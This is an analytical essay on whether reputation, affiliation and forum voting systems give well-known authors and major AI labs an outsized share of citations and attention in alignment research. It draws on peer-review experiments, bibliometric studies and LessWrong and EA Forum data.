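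*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided the problem of measuring quality by giving all reviewers the same manuscript, written by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a young researcher. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name.

When the paper carried the name of Smith, the laureate, 23 percent of reviewers recommended rejection. The share was 48 percent with no name and 65 percent with the name of Inoua, the novice.

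*Pandora's Box* reports that the researchers invited 3,300 people to review the paper and 821 agreed. The acceptance rate was ten percentage points higher for invitations with Smith's name than for those with Inoua's, so fame also helped the paper find reviewers. People who accept because they admire the author might be kinder to the paper, so the researchers randomly assigned the three versions among reviewers whose invitation had shown no name.

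The randomisation makes this strong evidence that the name changed the verdict. It is a weaker guide to the typical size of the effect, because it concerns one finance manuscript and compares a laureate with a novice, a much wider gap in standing than in most comparisons in science.

Other experiments have found weaker or less regular effects. In one described by Tomkins and colleagues, Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. Authors at the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked institutions did about as well under one system as the other. Authors at mid-ranked institutions did better when reviewers could see who they were, which a simple preference for prestige would not predict.

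*Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) is the study closest to alignment in subject matter. It covers 5,027 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. After ICLR switched from single-blind to double-blind review in 2018, the most prestigious authors' scores fell significantly. Because the study compared different years rather than randomising the type of review, other changes at the conference could have contributed to the fall.

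*Does Double Blind Peer Review Reduce Bias?* (2022), an article for Information Matters, reports that hiding authors' names reduced bias less than one might hope. Reviewers also disagreed more when they couldn't see the names. The names may have given reviewers useful information or led them all to make the same mistake, and we can't tell which from agreement alone.

Hiding names from machine-learning reviewers is difficult. Shah reports that just over half the papers submitted to a leading conference in 2019 were already online as preprints. For 21 percent of those, at least one reviewer had seen the preprint. At two top conferences, more than a third of reviewers searched online for a paper they were reviewing. A switch to double-blind review therefore removes only part of the influence of names, and its measured effect probably understates that influence.

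Names seem to matter less once a reviewer has formed an opinion. At a theoretical computer science conference in 2023, reviewers submitted their reviews before seeing the authors' names, then could change their scores after seeing them. Shah analysed 451 of these reviews and found that reviewers changed 7.1 percent of the scores. The changes were not significantly related to the rank of the authors' institutions. This fits the idea that reputation has most influence before people have read the paper, though reviewers may not have bothered to revise work they had finished.

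In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, single-blind reviewers, who could see authors' names, favoured papers with more senior co-authors. But their ratings predicted which submissions would eventually be published only about as well as those of blinded reviewers. If seniority had been a good guide to quality, the single-blind ratings should have predicted publication better.

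### The same paper in two journals

Some authors publish the same paper twice, which journals generally forbid. *The impact factor's Matthew effect* (Larivière and Gingras, 2009) used these duplicates to study the effect of the journal. It found 4,532 pairs of papers with the same title, first author and number of references, in journals with different impact factors. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its recent papers receive.

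The copy in the journal with the higher impact factor averaged 11.9 citations, and the other copy averaged 6.3. A few heavily cited papers raise these averages, and the medians were 2.7 and 1.6. The copy in the higher-impact journal had more citations in 44 percent of pairs and fewer in 22 percent, and the rest were tied. The gap varied by subject. In physics it was 10.0 to 3.6, while in mathematics there was no gap.

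The matching method will have included some pairs that were not identical. More importantly, both copies carry the same author's name, so the difference in citations is not a Matthew effect for authors. The better-known journal may give a paper prestige, or it may just have more readers. Either way, appearing in that journal can nearly double a paper's average citations without any change in its content.

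### Just above and just below the line

Recognition can also affect a career through funding. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs grants of €250,000. Reviewers score the applications, and everyone above a cut-off gets a grant. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off have nearly the same scores, so luck largely determines which of them get a grant.

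About 26 percent of the narrow winners later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 percent of the narrow losers. After eight years, the winners had received about €180,000 more in further funding than the losers, not counting the original grant. By 2018, 28 percent of the winners were full professors, compared with 19 percent of the losers. People with neighbouring scores on the same side of the cut-off showed no such differences.

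Part of the gap came from the applicants' own decisions, since only 40 percent of the narrow losers applied for a mid-career grant, compared with 59 percent of the narrow winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, with the same success rate per application, about 15 percent of them would have won instead of 10. This is a rough estimate, because the losers who didn't apply may have differed from those who did.

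The remaining gap could mean that reviewers favoured people who had already won. But the grant also gave winners time and money to prepare a better proposal, so the gap is strong evidence of cumulative advantage and weaker evidence of a Matthew effect. Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the cut-off, which counts against the explanation that winners had become more productive. The gap may not be the same size in other countries, because this programme was the main source of funding for young Dutch scientists and losing may have harmed a career more than it would elsewhere.

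### How the sizes compare

| Study | What differed | Without the advantage | With the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and colleagues | Author later won a major appointment | 68 citations over ten years | 92 citations |
| Doleac and colleagues | Author reached a top-five journal | Citations continue as before | 1–3 more a year for each earlier paper |
| Simcoe and Waguespack | Email named a working-group chair | About 9% chance of publication | About 15.5% |
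| Larivière and Gingras | Journal with a higher impact factor | 6.3 citations | 11.9 citations |
| Tomkins and colleagues | Reviewer saw a top company's name | Odds of a favourable score set at 1 | 2.1 |
| Huber and colleagues | Laureate's name instead of novice's | 35% of reviewers did not recommend rejection | 77% |
| Bol and colleagues | Narrowly won an early grant | 10% later won a mid-career grant | 26% |

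Azoulay and colleagues' figure covers only papers from the year before the appointment, which showed the largest effect. Simcoe and Waguespack's figures apply to individual submissions and exclude the general disadvantage of arriving at a busy time.

Where the table allows a ratio, the advantage multiplied the outcome by about 1.4 to 2.6. The outcomes are too different for an average to mean much. A review is one person's judgement at one moment, while ten years of citations come from many readers, some of whom have had time to test the work or hear criticism of it. This difference and the much wider gap in standing may help explain why the laureate's name had a larger effect than the Howard Hughes appointment.

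Each study also covers only part of a career, and an author's name can help again with every new paper. *The present and future of peer review* similarly notes that small biases in reviewing can accumulate into large disparities.

### What this suggests about alignment

None of these studies measured the Matthew effect in alignment research, but their results give some reason to expect a fairly large one. Azoulay and colleagues found bigger effects for novel work, for work that combined fields and for papers in less prestigious journals. Alignment is a young, interdisciplinary subject, and some of its central questions concern AI systems that do not exist yet, so readers often cannot check whether a proposal would work. Much of the research also appears without peer review, and in that respect it is more like the drafts people sent to the IETF on their own initiative, where a familiar name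 helped, than the working-group drafts, where it did not.

There are reasons to doubt this inference from other fields. Readers can repeat some prosaic alignment experiments if the authors release their code and data, which should make the quality of that work less uncertain than that of theoretical proposals. Most of the studies examined the names of individuals, journals or universities. Only Tomkins and colleagues estimated the effect of a technology company's name separately, and the 2017 web-search conference they studied may be a poor guide to how researchers react to Anthropic or OpenAI today.

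The finding that honours help little-known scientists most suggests that another success may add little to a well-known lab's reputation, while an endorsement from that lab could help an unknown researcher a lot. The lab may still have a large advantage over outsiders, but most of it would come from its existing reputation.

The measured sizes also suggest that if papers from the labs turn out to have five or ten times as many citations as comparable papers by outsiders, readers' reactions to the name on a single paper would probably explain only part of the difference. The rest would have to come from advantages that built up over many papers or from differences in the work itself.

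## Have lab-affiliated authors received more citations than their share of papers?

The big AI companies' share of citations has been about twice their share of papers. The most direct evidence is in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, which covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). Of these, 1,178 were about safety and reliability.

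Many AI papers have authors at several institutions, so the researchers used fractional counting, which divides a paper and its citations among institutions according to each one's share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI is credited with half the paper and half its citations.

Counted this way, the companies had 1,527 papers and 119,845 citations, and the universities had 3,578 papers and 78,858 citations. The companies wrote about 30 percent of the papers and received about 60 percent of the citations. They averaged 78 citations per paper, about 3.6 times the universities' average of 22.

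| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper | Share of papers | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 | 19.0% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 | 1.3% | 8.9% |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 | 7.2% | 6.0% |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 | 70.1% | 39.7% |

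Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together wrote 21 percent of the papers and received 48 percent of the citations. Microsoft's share of citations was slightly smaller than its share of papers, and its average of 32 citations per paper was close to the University of Washington's 30. Microsoft is one of the world's richest and best-known companies, so money and a famous name are not enough to produce a gap as large as the three labs had.

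### The safety papers

The researchers found the safety papers by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "alignment", "risk", "bias" and "privacy", and then had a language model check the matches. The set is much broader than alignment research, which was one of eight categories. The others included testing and evaluation, interpretability, ethics and bias, and privacy and security.

With fractional counting, the companies wrote 255 of the 693 safety papers, or 37 percent. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* describes their lead in citations as larger in safety research than in generative AI as a whole. Anthropic had the most citations, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and each had far more than any of the six universities.

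The companies' lead came mainly from papers on alignment and on testing and evaluation. In ethics and bias, the universities received far more citations than the companies. Google DeepMind also published more safety papers than any of the universities. Anthropic and OpenAI did not have a comparable lead in output, so their position depended on how often other researchers cited each paper.

Some topics attract more citations than others, whoever writes about them. The researchers tried to allow for this by accounting for whether a paper was about safety and which of the eight categories it belonged to when they estimated its chance of being among the most-cited 1 percent. The odds were about 4.5 times as high for company papers as for university papers. The chance was under 2 percent for university papers and as much as 9 percent for company papers.

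The 9 percent figure can apply only to some categories. The top 1 percent of the whole set contains about 94 papers, and the companies had authors on roughly 2,500 papers. Even if the companies had written all 94, a company paper's overall chance of being in the top 1 percent would be under 4 percent.

This analysis makes it less likely that the companies' lead comes only from working on safety, or on a particular kind of safety. But a category such as "alignment" covers both popular and obscure subjects, and papers outside safety had no subcategories. The analysis also didn't adjust for publication date, although older papers have had longer to gather citations. And because it looked only at the top 1 percent, it can't show whether an ordinary company paper did better than an ordinary university paper.

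### Gaps in the data

Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. It contained nothing by Anthropic, so the researchers took Anthropic's papers from the company's website, and they also added papers from OpenAI's website. Some of these came from a list used for *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. That report used a narrower definition of safety and counted only 80 papers from the three labs between January 2022 and July 2024.

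The companies' averages may not be quite comparable with the universities'. A university paper entered the set if its title or abstract contained a term such as "language model" or "transformer", however minor the paper was. Anthropic and OpenAI choose what to put on their websites and may leave out work they consider unimportant, which would raise their averages. But the researchers also counted the two companies' research blog posts as papers, which would lower the averages if other researchers seldom cite the posts.

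The dataset understates the companies' lead because of its largest known omission. InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions using human feedback, had about 13,000 citations, but the dataset contained only an earlier version of the work, with no citation count. Including the full paper would raise the companies' share of citations from 60 to about 63 percent.

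The averages depend heavily on a few highly cited papers. InstructGPT had about as many citations as all 433 of the University of Washington's papers combined, and including it would raise OpenAI's average from 278 citations to more than 450. OpenAI and Anthropic each had fewer than 65 papers after fractional counting, so one or two such papers could account for much of their lead.

The Google DeepMind figures cover all of Google, and many of the papers came from other parts of the company, so the figures are weak evidence about DeepMind's own reputation. But the gap remains when Google is excluded. The other four companies wrote 13.5 percent of the remaining papers and received 39 percent of the citations.

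The comparison also covers only six leading American universities. Their researchers already have a well-known affiliation, so the gap between a lab and an obscure university could be larger.

### Typical papers and hits

If a few highly cited papers account for the companies' high averages, most authors at those companies may have no advantage. The median helps to check this because it is the citation count of the middle paper when papers are ranked by citations, so a few highly cited papers barely affect it.

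Färber and Tampakis studied AI papers published in journals and at conferences from 2012 to 2021 in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023). About 72,000 papers had only university authors, 1,500 had only company authors, and 3,800 had both. The company-only papers averaged 83.6 citations, nearly five times as many as the university-only papers, and the joint papers averaged 70.

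They then repeated the comparison without the most successful companies, at five major AI conferences, and in electrical engineering:

| Papers compared | University mean | Company mean | University median | Company median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, without Google | 17.2 | 41.3 | 3 | 5 |
| AI, without the three biggest companies | 17.2 | 24.3 | 3 | 4 |
| Five AI conferences | 24.3 | 80.1 | 5 | 5 |
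| Electrical engineering | 8.3 | 7.4 | 2 | 2 |

At the leading conferences, company papers averaged more than three times as many citations as university papers, but the medians were the same, so the companies' advantage was in their most cited papers. These papers had all passed review, so they were probably more alike in quality than AI papers as a whole. In the wider set of AI papers, the typical company paper received only one or two more citations than the typical university paper.

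Google wrote nearly one in seven of the companies' papers and received most of their citations. Google, Microsoft and Facebook together received almost 80 percent. A researcher at an ordinary company had a much smaller advantage than the overall average.

Industry funding is associated with a larger difference in how many citations a typical paper receives. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used acknowledgements to identify who funded about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. Papers with industry funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for those with only public or non-profit funding and 10 for those with no stated funding. The means were 304, 171 and 49.

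These medians show that papers with industry funding did well, but they do not measure the advantage of working at a lab. A company may fund a professor whose paper has no company authors, and a lab employee's paper may appear unfunded because there was no grant to acknowledge. Companies might also choose to fund researchers whose work would have been heavily cited anyway.

Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12 percent of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of unfunded ones. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it uses the h5-index, the largest number *h* for which a group has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. The index was 570 for industry-funded papers and 893 for papers with other funding, and dividing each by the number of papers in its group gives about 12 and 4 percent. An industry-funded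 paper therefore needed only 570 citations to count as high-impact, while one with other funding needed 893.

The paper also overstates how much of the variation in citations funding explains. It gives a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and describes this as 13.3 percent of the variation. The share explained is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2 percent. Most of the differences in citations were between papers with the same kind of funding.

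Well-known universities have often matched companies on typical papers. Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *The Elephant in the Room*, studied 78,187 papers on natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. They divided each paper's citations by the number of years since publication, because some companies, such as Meta, started publishing much later than most universities. The medians and means for some of the main institutions were:

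| Institution | Median citations per year | Mean citations per year |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 8.0 | 25.5 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 4.5 | 15.5 |
| University of Washington | 3.6 | 11.4 |
| MIT | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| Stanford | 3.2 | 16.2 |
| Microsoft | 2.8 | 9.1 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| IBM | 1.6 | 6.5 |

Meta was well ahead, but the other companies and universities overlapped. Typical papers from Washington, MIT and Stanford were cited more than Microsoft's, and Stanford had a slightly higher mean than Alphabet. One reason for the overlap is that Abdalla and colleagues gave full credit to every institution with an author on a paper, so a heavily cited paper with authors at Google and Stanford would raise both institutions' figures. They also took their companies from a list of publicly traded firms, so OpenAI was missing.

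*Still a drop in the bucket*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), offers some evidence that companies do not generally lead in citations for safety research. ETO used a machine-learning model to identify about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023 that were related to safety, which it defined very broadly. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford published the most articles. Carnegie Mellon published the most articles that ranked in the top 10 percent by citations for their year.

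This is compatible with the labs' large lead in total citations. Such a ranking counts a paper that just enters the top 10 percent the same as one with 13,000 citations, so a university can have the largest number of highly cited papers while a lab has the few with the most citations. ETO also defines the field more broadly. Its set is almost forty times the size of the one with 1,178 papers, so a lab could dominate a small subject such as alignment without ranking high in it.

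### How much of the field comes from the labs?

The 30 percent figure is the companies' share of papers from eleven institutions, and their share of the whole field is smaller. The three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026. About 2,328 of them were on AI safety, according to a language model that classified them by title and abstract. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 of these, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together that is at most about a tenth of the AI safety papers, since some may have authors from more than one lab.

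The labs contributed to more papers than they led. Google DeepMind, for example, was the main organisation behind 42 of its 107 papers. MATS, a fellowship programme, led 48, and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, led 46. The counts for MATS and Mila are somewhat generous, because the standard of evidence for attributing a paper was looser for fellowships and institutes than for companies. But lab researchers evidently do much of their published conference work as co-authors or mentors on other people's projects.

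Fractional counting gives a fair account of who wrote the papers, but it can understate how many citations go to papers that carry a lab's name. If one of a paper's ten authors works at DeepMind and the others at a university, DeepMind is credited with a tenth of the citations. But readers may cite the paper more because DeepMind's name is on the first page, and the university would then get most of the credit for those extra citations.

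Most of the recent growth has come from researchers outside the specialist safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at these conferences had a link to such an organisation or to a funder of safety research. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. These counts exclude the preprints, reports and blog posts that many safety researchers and the labs publish instead. Still, the labs' share of the field's papers has probably fallen as more university researchers have taken up the subject.

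A few years earlier, the field was smaller and specialist organisations made up a larger part of it. In one hand-compiled bibliography, 73 of the 92 technical safety papers from 2019 came from organisations with at least a partial focus on safety, including DeepMind, OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The organisations' citation totals already differed so much that the compilers needed a magnified chart to show the smaller ones.

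The bibliography probably overstates how concentrated the field was, because its compilers found many papers by asking organisations what they had published. They included AugMix, a paper on making image classifiers more reliable, which had DeepMind co-authors. They left out a paper on a closely related subject that had the same first author, came out the same year and had four times as many citations, but had no DeepMind co-authors. The compilers added it after a reader pointed this out.

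Choices like this can create part of a citation gap. If a lab's name helps a borderline paper count as safety research, while an equally relevant university paper counts as ordinary machine learning, the lab's share of the field will look larger than it is. In this case the excluded paper had more citations, so the outsiders' citation record also looked worse.

The labs are less central in co-authorship. *What holds AI safety together?*, a 2026 analysis by social science PhD students, mapped co-authorship in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were the three institutions with the most papers, but elite universities ranked highest on a centrality measure that gives more weight to institutions whose collaborators are themselves well connected. Many of the authors who linked different parts of the network had worked in more than one place, often moving between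 universities and companies in mid-career.

The students chose the 200 papers by hand, starting with well-known ones and checking reading lists and online forums. They wanted the sample to represent what people in the field regard as its canon, so it already reflects recognition. It shows that the labs are prominent among well-known papers, but not that they write an unusual share of all papers.

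Readers of *What holds AI safety together?* objected that 200 papers was too few. One said that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and suggested that fellowships might make universities look more central than they are because they borrow mentors from other institutions. The students agreed this was possible, added that fellows might list their university as their affiliation, and planned to check how common this was.

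### What could explain the gap?

Companies clearly lead in total citations, and most of that lead comes from a few companies and their most-cited papers. The evidence is mixed on whether companies' typical papers also receive more citations. None of these studies shows how much of the lead is a Matthew effect, because several other causes could produce the same totals.

Companies recruit successful scientists from universities, so they may get more citations because their researchers write better papers. Färber and Tampakis note a finding by Jurowetzki and colleagues that AI researchers who move to a company initially receive more citations than before. Ability alone is unlikely to explain this increase, since the researchers are the same people. But they gain computing power and a better-known employer at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate, and companies may hire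 people whose careers are already advancing quickly.

Company papers may receive more citations because companies have more computing power, and data that outsiders cannot use. The timing of the gap supports this explanation. Färber and Tampakis found almost no difference in citations between company and university papers from 2012, but among papers from 2015, company papers averaged about 300 citations and university papers about 21. In those years, deep learning, which needs large amounts of data and computing power, was taking over AI research. Google and Microsoft were already famous in 2012, so general fame cannot explain why the gap appeared when it did, though their reputations within AI may have grown.

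The lack of a gap in electrical engineering also suggests that a company's name does not automatically attract citations, though the companies that publish in that field may be different ones with less famous research groups.

Company papers may receive more citations because they cover subjects that more people are writing about. But Färber and Tampakis describe an analysis by Klinger and colleagues of about 90,000 preprints, in which papers with company authors had more citations even after allowing for topic, year and the number of institutions, so topic seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

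It probably explains something, though. Liang and Yu's *Tracing Research Inequality in NLP* found that teams at richer institutions published more on subjects that were gaining popularity, such as language models, while poorer teams were concentrated in declining ones, such as grammar correction. They had no direct measure of most institutions' wealth, so they estimated it with a model trained on the research spending of American universities. Two of the model's most important inputs were the numbers of papers and citations, so the institutions they classed as rich were partly those that were already successful.

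Researchers who use a company's software, model or training method usually cite the paper that introduced it. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of PyTorch, a free machine-learning library from Meta. These citations show only that the product was useful.

Liang and Yu used a language model to classify why researchers cited papers on natural language processing from 2010 onwards. About half of the citations gave background, a third were for using a method, and the rest discussed results. If a third of the companies' citations in the generative AI data were also for using a method, removing them and leaving the universities' citations untouched would reduce the companies' share from 60 to 50 percent, still well above their 30 percent of the papers. The real effect could be larger, because a highly cited paper that introduces a popular method may get far more than a third of its citations from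 researchers who use it.

Liang and Yu found that roughly a third of poorer teams' citations of richer teams were initially for using a method, and that this share fell by about half a percentage point a year, to roughly a quarter. They suspect that poorer teams could no longer afford to use the newest methods. If so, those teams were increasingly citing well-resourced work that they could not build on or test themselves.

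If companies publish only their more interesting results, their average paper will look better than it would if they published everything. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* finds a steep fall in Google DeepMind's public output between 2023 and 2024, and cites a newspaper report that the company was holding back research to protect its competitive position. The fall may also reflect DeepMind's shift from pure research to building products.

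Citations between companies probably explain a small part of the companies' citation lead. Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers about two percentage points more often than average, but papers with other funding, or none, favoured their own group even more strongly. The companies' lead must therefore depend largely on citations from people outside industry.

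**Status.** Readers may notice, trust and cite a paper because it comes from a well-known lab. This is the Matthew effect, and it is the hardest of these causes to isolate because none of these studies changed the name on a paper while keeping the paper the same. The 3.6-fold gap in citations per paper is larger than any effect of names that researchers have measured in other sciences, so status alone probably cannot explain it.

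The equal medians at AI conferences also count against the simple explanation that a company's name adds citations to every paper. If it did, the typical company paper should have received more citations too, unless it was otherwise less interesting to other researchers. Status could still matter a good deal for the most cited papers. A company's name may bring a promising paper a few dozen extra early readers. This may have little effect on most papers but a very large effect on the few that become highly cited, because early citations attract later ones.

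The causes can also reinforce each other, for example when a lab's reputation helps it recruit able researchers. Separating the causes requires comparing papers of similar quality from inside and outside the labs, such as two papers that report the same finding.

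## Do forums, social media and AI search tools favour authors who are already known?

Alignment researchers often find the papers they cite on a forum, on X (formerly Twitter) or by asking a language model. Through all three, work that already has attention tends to get more. It is less clear whether well-known authors have an advantage beyond that. Most of the authors whom LessWrong writers linked to most often in 2022 did not work at AI labs.

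### How karma works

On LessWrong, the karma users have earned from other people's votes determines how much their own votes count. Clicking a button gives a normal vote, and holding it down gives a strong one. The site's page on voting, by jimrandomh and others, lists the weights in points. Some of them are:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
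| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The scale on the EA Forum's *Vote strength* page is the same.

A strong vote from someone with 10,000 karma counts as much as nine votes from newcomers. But voting power grows much more slowly than karma, so that vote is worth only one and a half times as much as a strong vote from someone with 1,000 karma. Under Price's rule, a paper with ten times the citations gains new ones almost ten times as fast, so this part of the karma system compounds much more weakly than citations do.

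According to LessWrong's FAQ, the front page ranks recent posts by a formula, borrowed from the site Hacker News, that balances a post's karma against its age. A post with more karma therefore stays near the top for longer, where more people can vote for it. One reader complained below the FAQ that early comments also collect votes, rise to the top and then keep collecting them, because few people scroll down to the later ones. The reader suggested ranking comments by votes per view.

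LessWrong moderators add a second filter by choosing about three posts a week to "curate". Curated posts appear in their own section of the front page and are emailed to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Typically, over half of the subscribers open the email. Users published 5,330 posts in 2022, so curating three a week would cover about 3 percent of them.

None of these rules refers to an author's employer or fame, but a reputation can still help. Readers can subscribe to particular authors and see a user's karma by hovering over their name. A well-known author is therefore likely to get more votes in the first hours, when a few votes affect a post's position most.

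### Who gets into the Alignment Forum?

The Alignment Forum is more selective. Its members can post without approval, and their votes count towards a separate karma score. Any member can also promote other people's work by copying a post or comment there from LessWrong, according to the forum's *Welcome and FAQ*.

Non-members can also submit work to the AI Alignment Forum, but a member or moderator has to approve it. The work appears on LessWrong at once, and the Alignment Forum promises a decision within three days, with at least a one-sentence explanation for any rejection. In a discussion called *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a moderator compared members to curators and noted that most people with posts on the forum were not members.

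Knowing a member can make it easier to get a post onto the Alignment Forum. In the same discussion, titled *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a PhD student working on interpretability said they had applied for membership twice in 2020 and heard nothing. The student's co-author, Owen, was already a member and knew a moderator, who offered to promote their post from LessWrong. They published it from Owen's account instead. A moderator replied that the bar for membership was high because members decide what to promote.

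This is one person's experience, and neglect may explain it better than favouritism. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator admitted that nobody had paid much attention to adding users for a time. The moderator planned to choose new members by reading their past comments and asking whether they were reliably worth promoting. This method judges people by their work, but it can only help those whose work a moderator has noticed.

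### Should trusted users' votes count for more?

EA Forum users have argued for years about whether the forum favours authors who are already known. Arepo (2022), in *Revisiting the karma system*, objected that weighted votes encourage groupthink. Users with the most karma tend to be the most active and committed, so they are more likely to hold the community's existing views, and their heavier votes help decide what everyone else reads.

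Stefan Schubert replied that the differences in voting power should be larger, because the opinions of the best-informed users are more useful. Guy Raveh doubted that karma identifies those users. Someone who has been active on a forum for years may know what its other members think without knowing much about the world. Schubert accepted that karma rewards quantity too much. Another user, MichaelStJules, reported ranking high on the forum mainly because of many comments that had received one or two votes each.

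MichaelStJules also worried that one established user could push a new post off the front page with a single strong downvote. An author with a lot of karma has some protection, because their own vote counts towards the post's score. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that this was rarely a problem there, because many of the most active voters use a page that lists every post, and a negative score tends to attract a little extra attention.

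In a forum poll titled *Vote power should scale with karma*, one commenter also defended weighted votes on practical grounds, saying that they kept moderation manageable. The commenter usually agreed with the outcome when a post fell below zero. Critics sometimes overstate the gap in voting power. In *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, a commenter was alarmed that insiders could have 16 times the voting power of outsiders, but another had just pointed out that nobody on the EA Forum had reached 25,000 karma, so the strongest vote anyone could cast was worth nine points.

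Linch, another user, suggested ranking posts by weighted and unweighted votes and comparing the results. This would show how much the weights change the ranking, but readers would need an independent measure of quality to tell which ranking was better. Schubert's defence is plausible but unproven without such a measure.

### What one early vote can do

Who casts the early votes matters more if those votes do more than reflect quality. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested whether they do, on a site where users posted news stories and voted on comments. Over five months, the researchers randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. Some comments received an upvote as soon as they appeared, some a downvote, and others neither.

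The first person to see a comment with the added upvote was 32 percent more likely to upvote it than someone who saw a comment without it. Later users did not correct the difference, and the comments with the added upvote ended up with scores 25 percent higher on average. The researchers chose these comments at random, so better quality does not explain their higher scores.

The downvotes had no lasting effect on average. Some users followed them, but others voted the comment back up. Herding on this site therefore raised the scores of lucky comments without lowering those of unlucky ones. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the fake votes attracted more voters, but part of the effect came from people changing their opinion of the comment.

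Herding could be weaker or stronger in alignment discussions than in the experiment. A LessWrong post about the experiment, *Meta: social influence bias and the karma system*, points out that the researchers found herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but did not detect any in information technology or economics, so technical discussions may be less vulnerable. However, unlike the site in the experiment, LessWrong sorts comments by popularity, so an early vote there can affect how many people see a comment as well as what they think of it. The first vote on LessWrong can also be worth nine points or more instead of one.

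This experiment varied the votes and not the author's name, so it shows what happens once a post has an early lead but does not measure a Matthew effect. Well-known authors benefit if they get such leads more often, which seems likely, but the experiment did not test this.

### Whom did LessWrong favour?

Links from later posts are the closest thing LessWrong has to citations. In December 2023, Raemon (2023), a member of the LessWrong team, counted them for posts published in 2022 and released the results in *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count*. These were the six posts with the most links:

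| Post | Author and affiliation in 2022 | Karma | Links from other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 870 | 157 |
| "Simulators" | janus, Conjecture | 612 | 123 |
| "A central AI alignment problem" | Nate Soares, MIRI | 273 | 90 |
| "Without specific countermeasures…" | Ajeya Cotra, Open Philanthropy | 367 | 84 |
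| "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" | Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | 334 | 73 |
| "Reward is not the optimization target" | Alex Turner, Center for Human-Compatible AI | 341 | 46 |

Conjecture was an alignment start-up in London and Open Philanthropy was a grant-maker, so none of these five authors worked at a lab. The highest-ranked post presenting a lab's own research was about an Anthropic paper and came around fortieth, with 20 links. A post by Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, had 13 links.

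Forum fame and lab fame were therefore largely separate in 2022, but the forum had its own established names. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and co-founded MIRI, whose staff wrote four of the ten most-linked posts. This might be a Matthew effect within the forum, or MIRI's staff may have written the posts that most needed an answer. "Simulators" succeeded even though janus wrote it under a pseudonym, so academic credentials were not necessary.

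The ranking probably exaggerates the separation because it counts only links to LessWrong posts. Lab researchers mostly published papers, and a forum post that discussed one would usually link to the paper. InstructGPT, the heavily cited OpenAI paper, came out in the same year and could not appear in the ranking.

Links and karma also measured different things. Paul Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", had 862 karma but only 28 links. "How likely is deceptive alignment?", by Evan Hubinger of MIRI, had 101 karma and 35 links from other authors. Later writers evidently did not just link to the highest-scoring posts. Some of the links, like some citations, will have come from people who disagreed.

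Some of these authors later moved to the labs. Turner went to Google DeepMind, as did Neel Nanda, whose post ranked seventh, and Hubinger went to Anthropic. The pattern may have changed since then. Raemon also compiled an all-time list, but there seems to be no comparable ranking for later years and no published study of how karma varies with an author's employer.

### A second look at old posts

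LessWrong users can revise their first impressions in an annual review, where they vote on posts from the previous year. By then the initial excitement has passed and some claims have had time to be proved wrong. In the first round, any eligible user can vote for any post from that year, and posts with votes from at least two people advance. Users then write reviews, which can argue that a post should rank higher or lower, before a final vote. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* explains that the first round exists because the number of posts had grown too large, from 1,500 in the first review to 4,250 for 2021.

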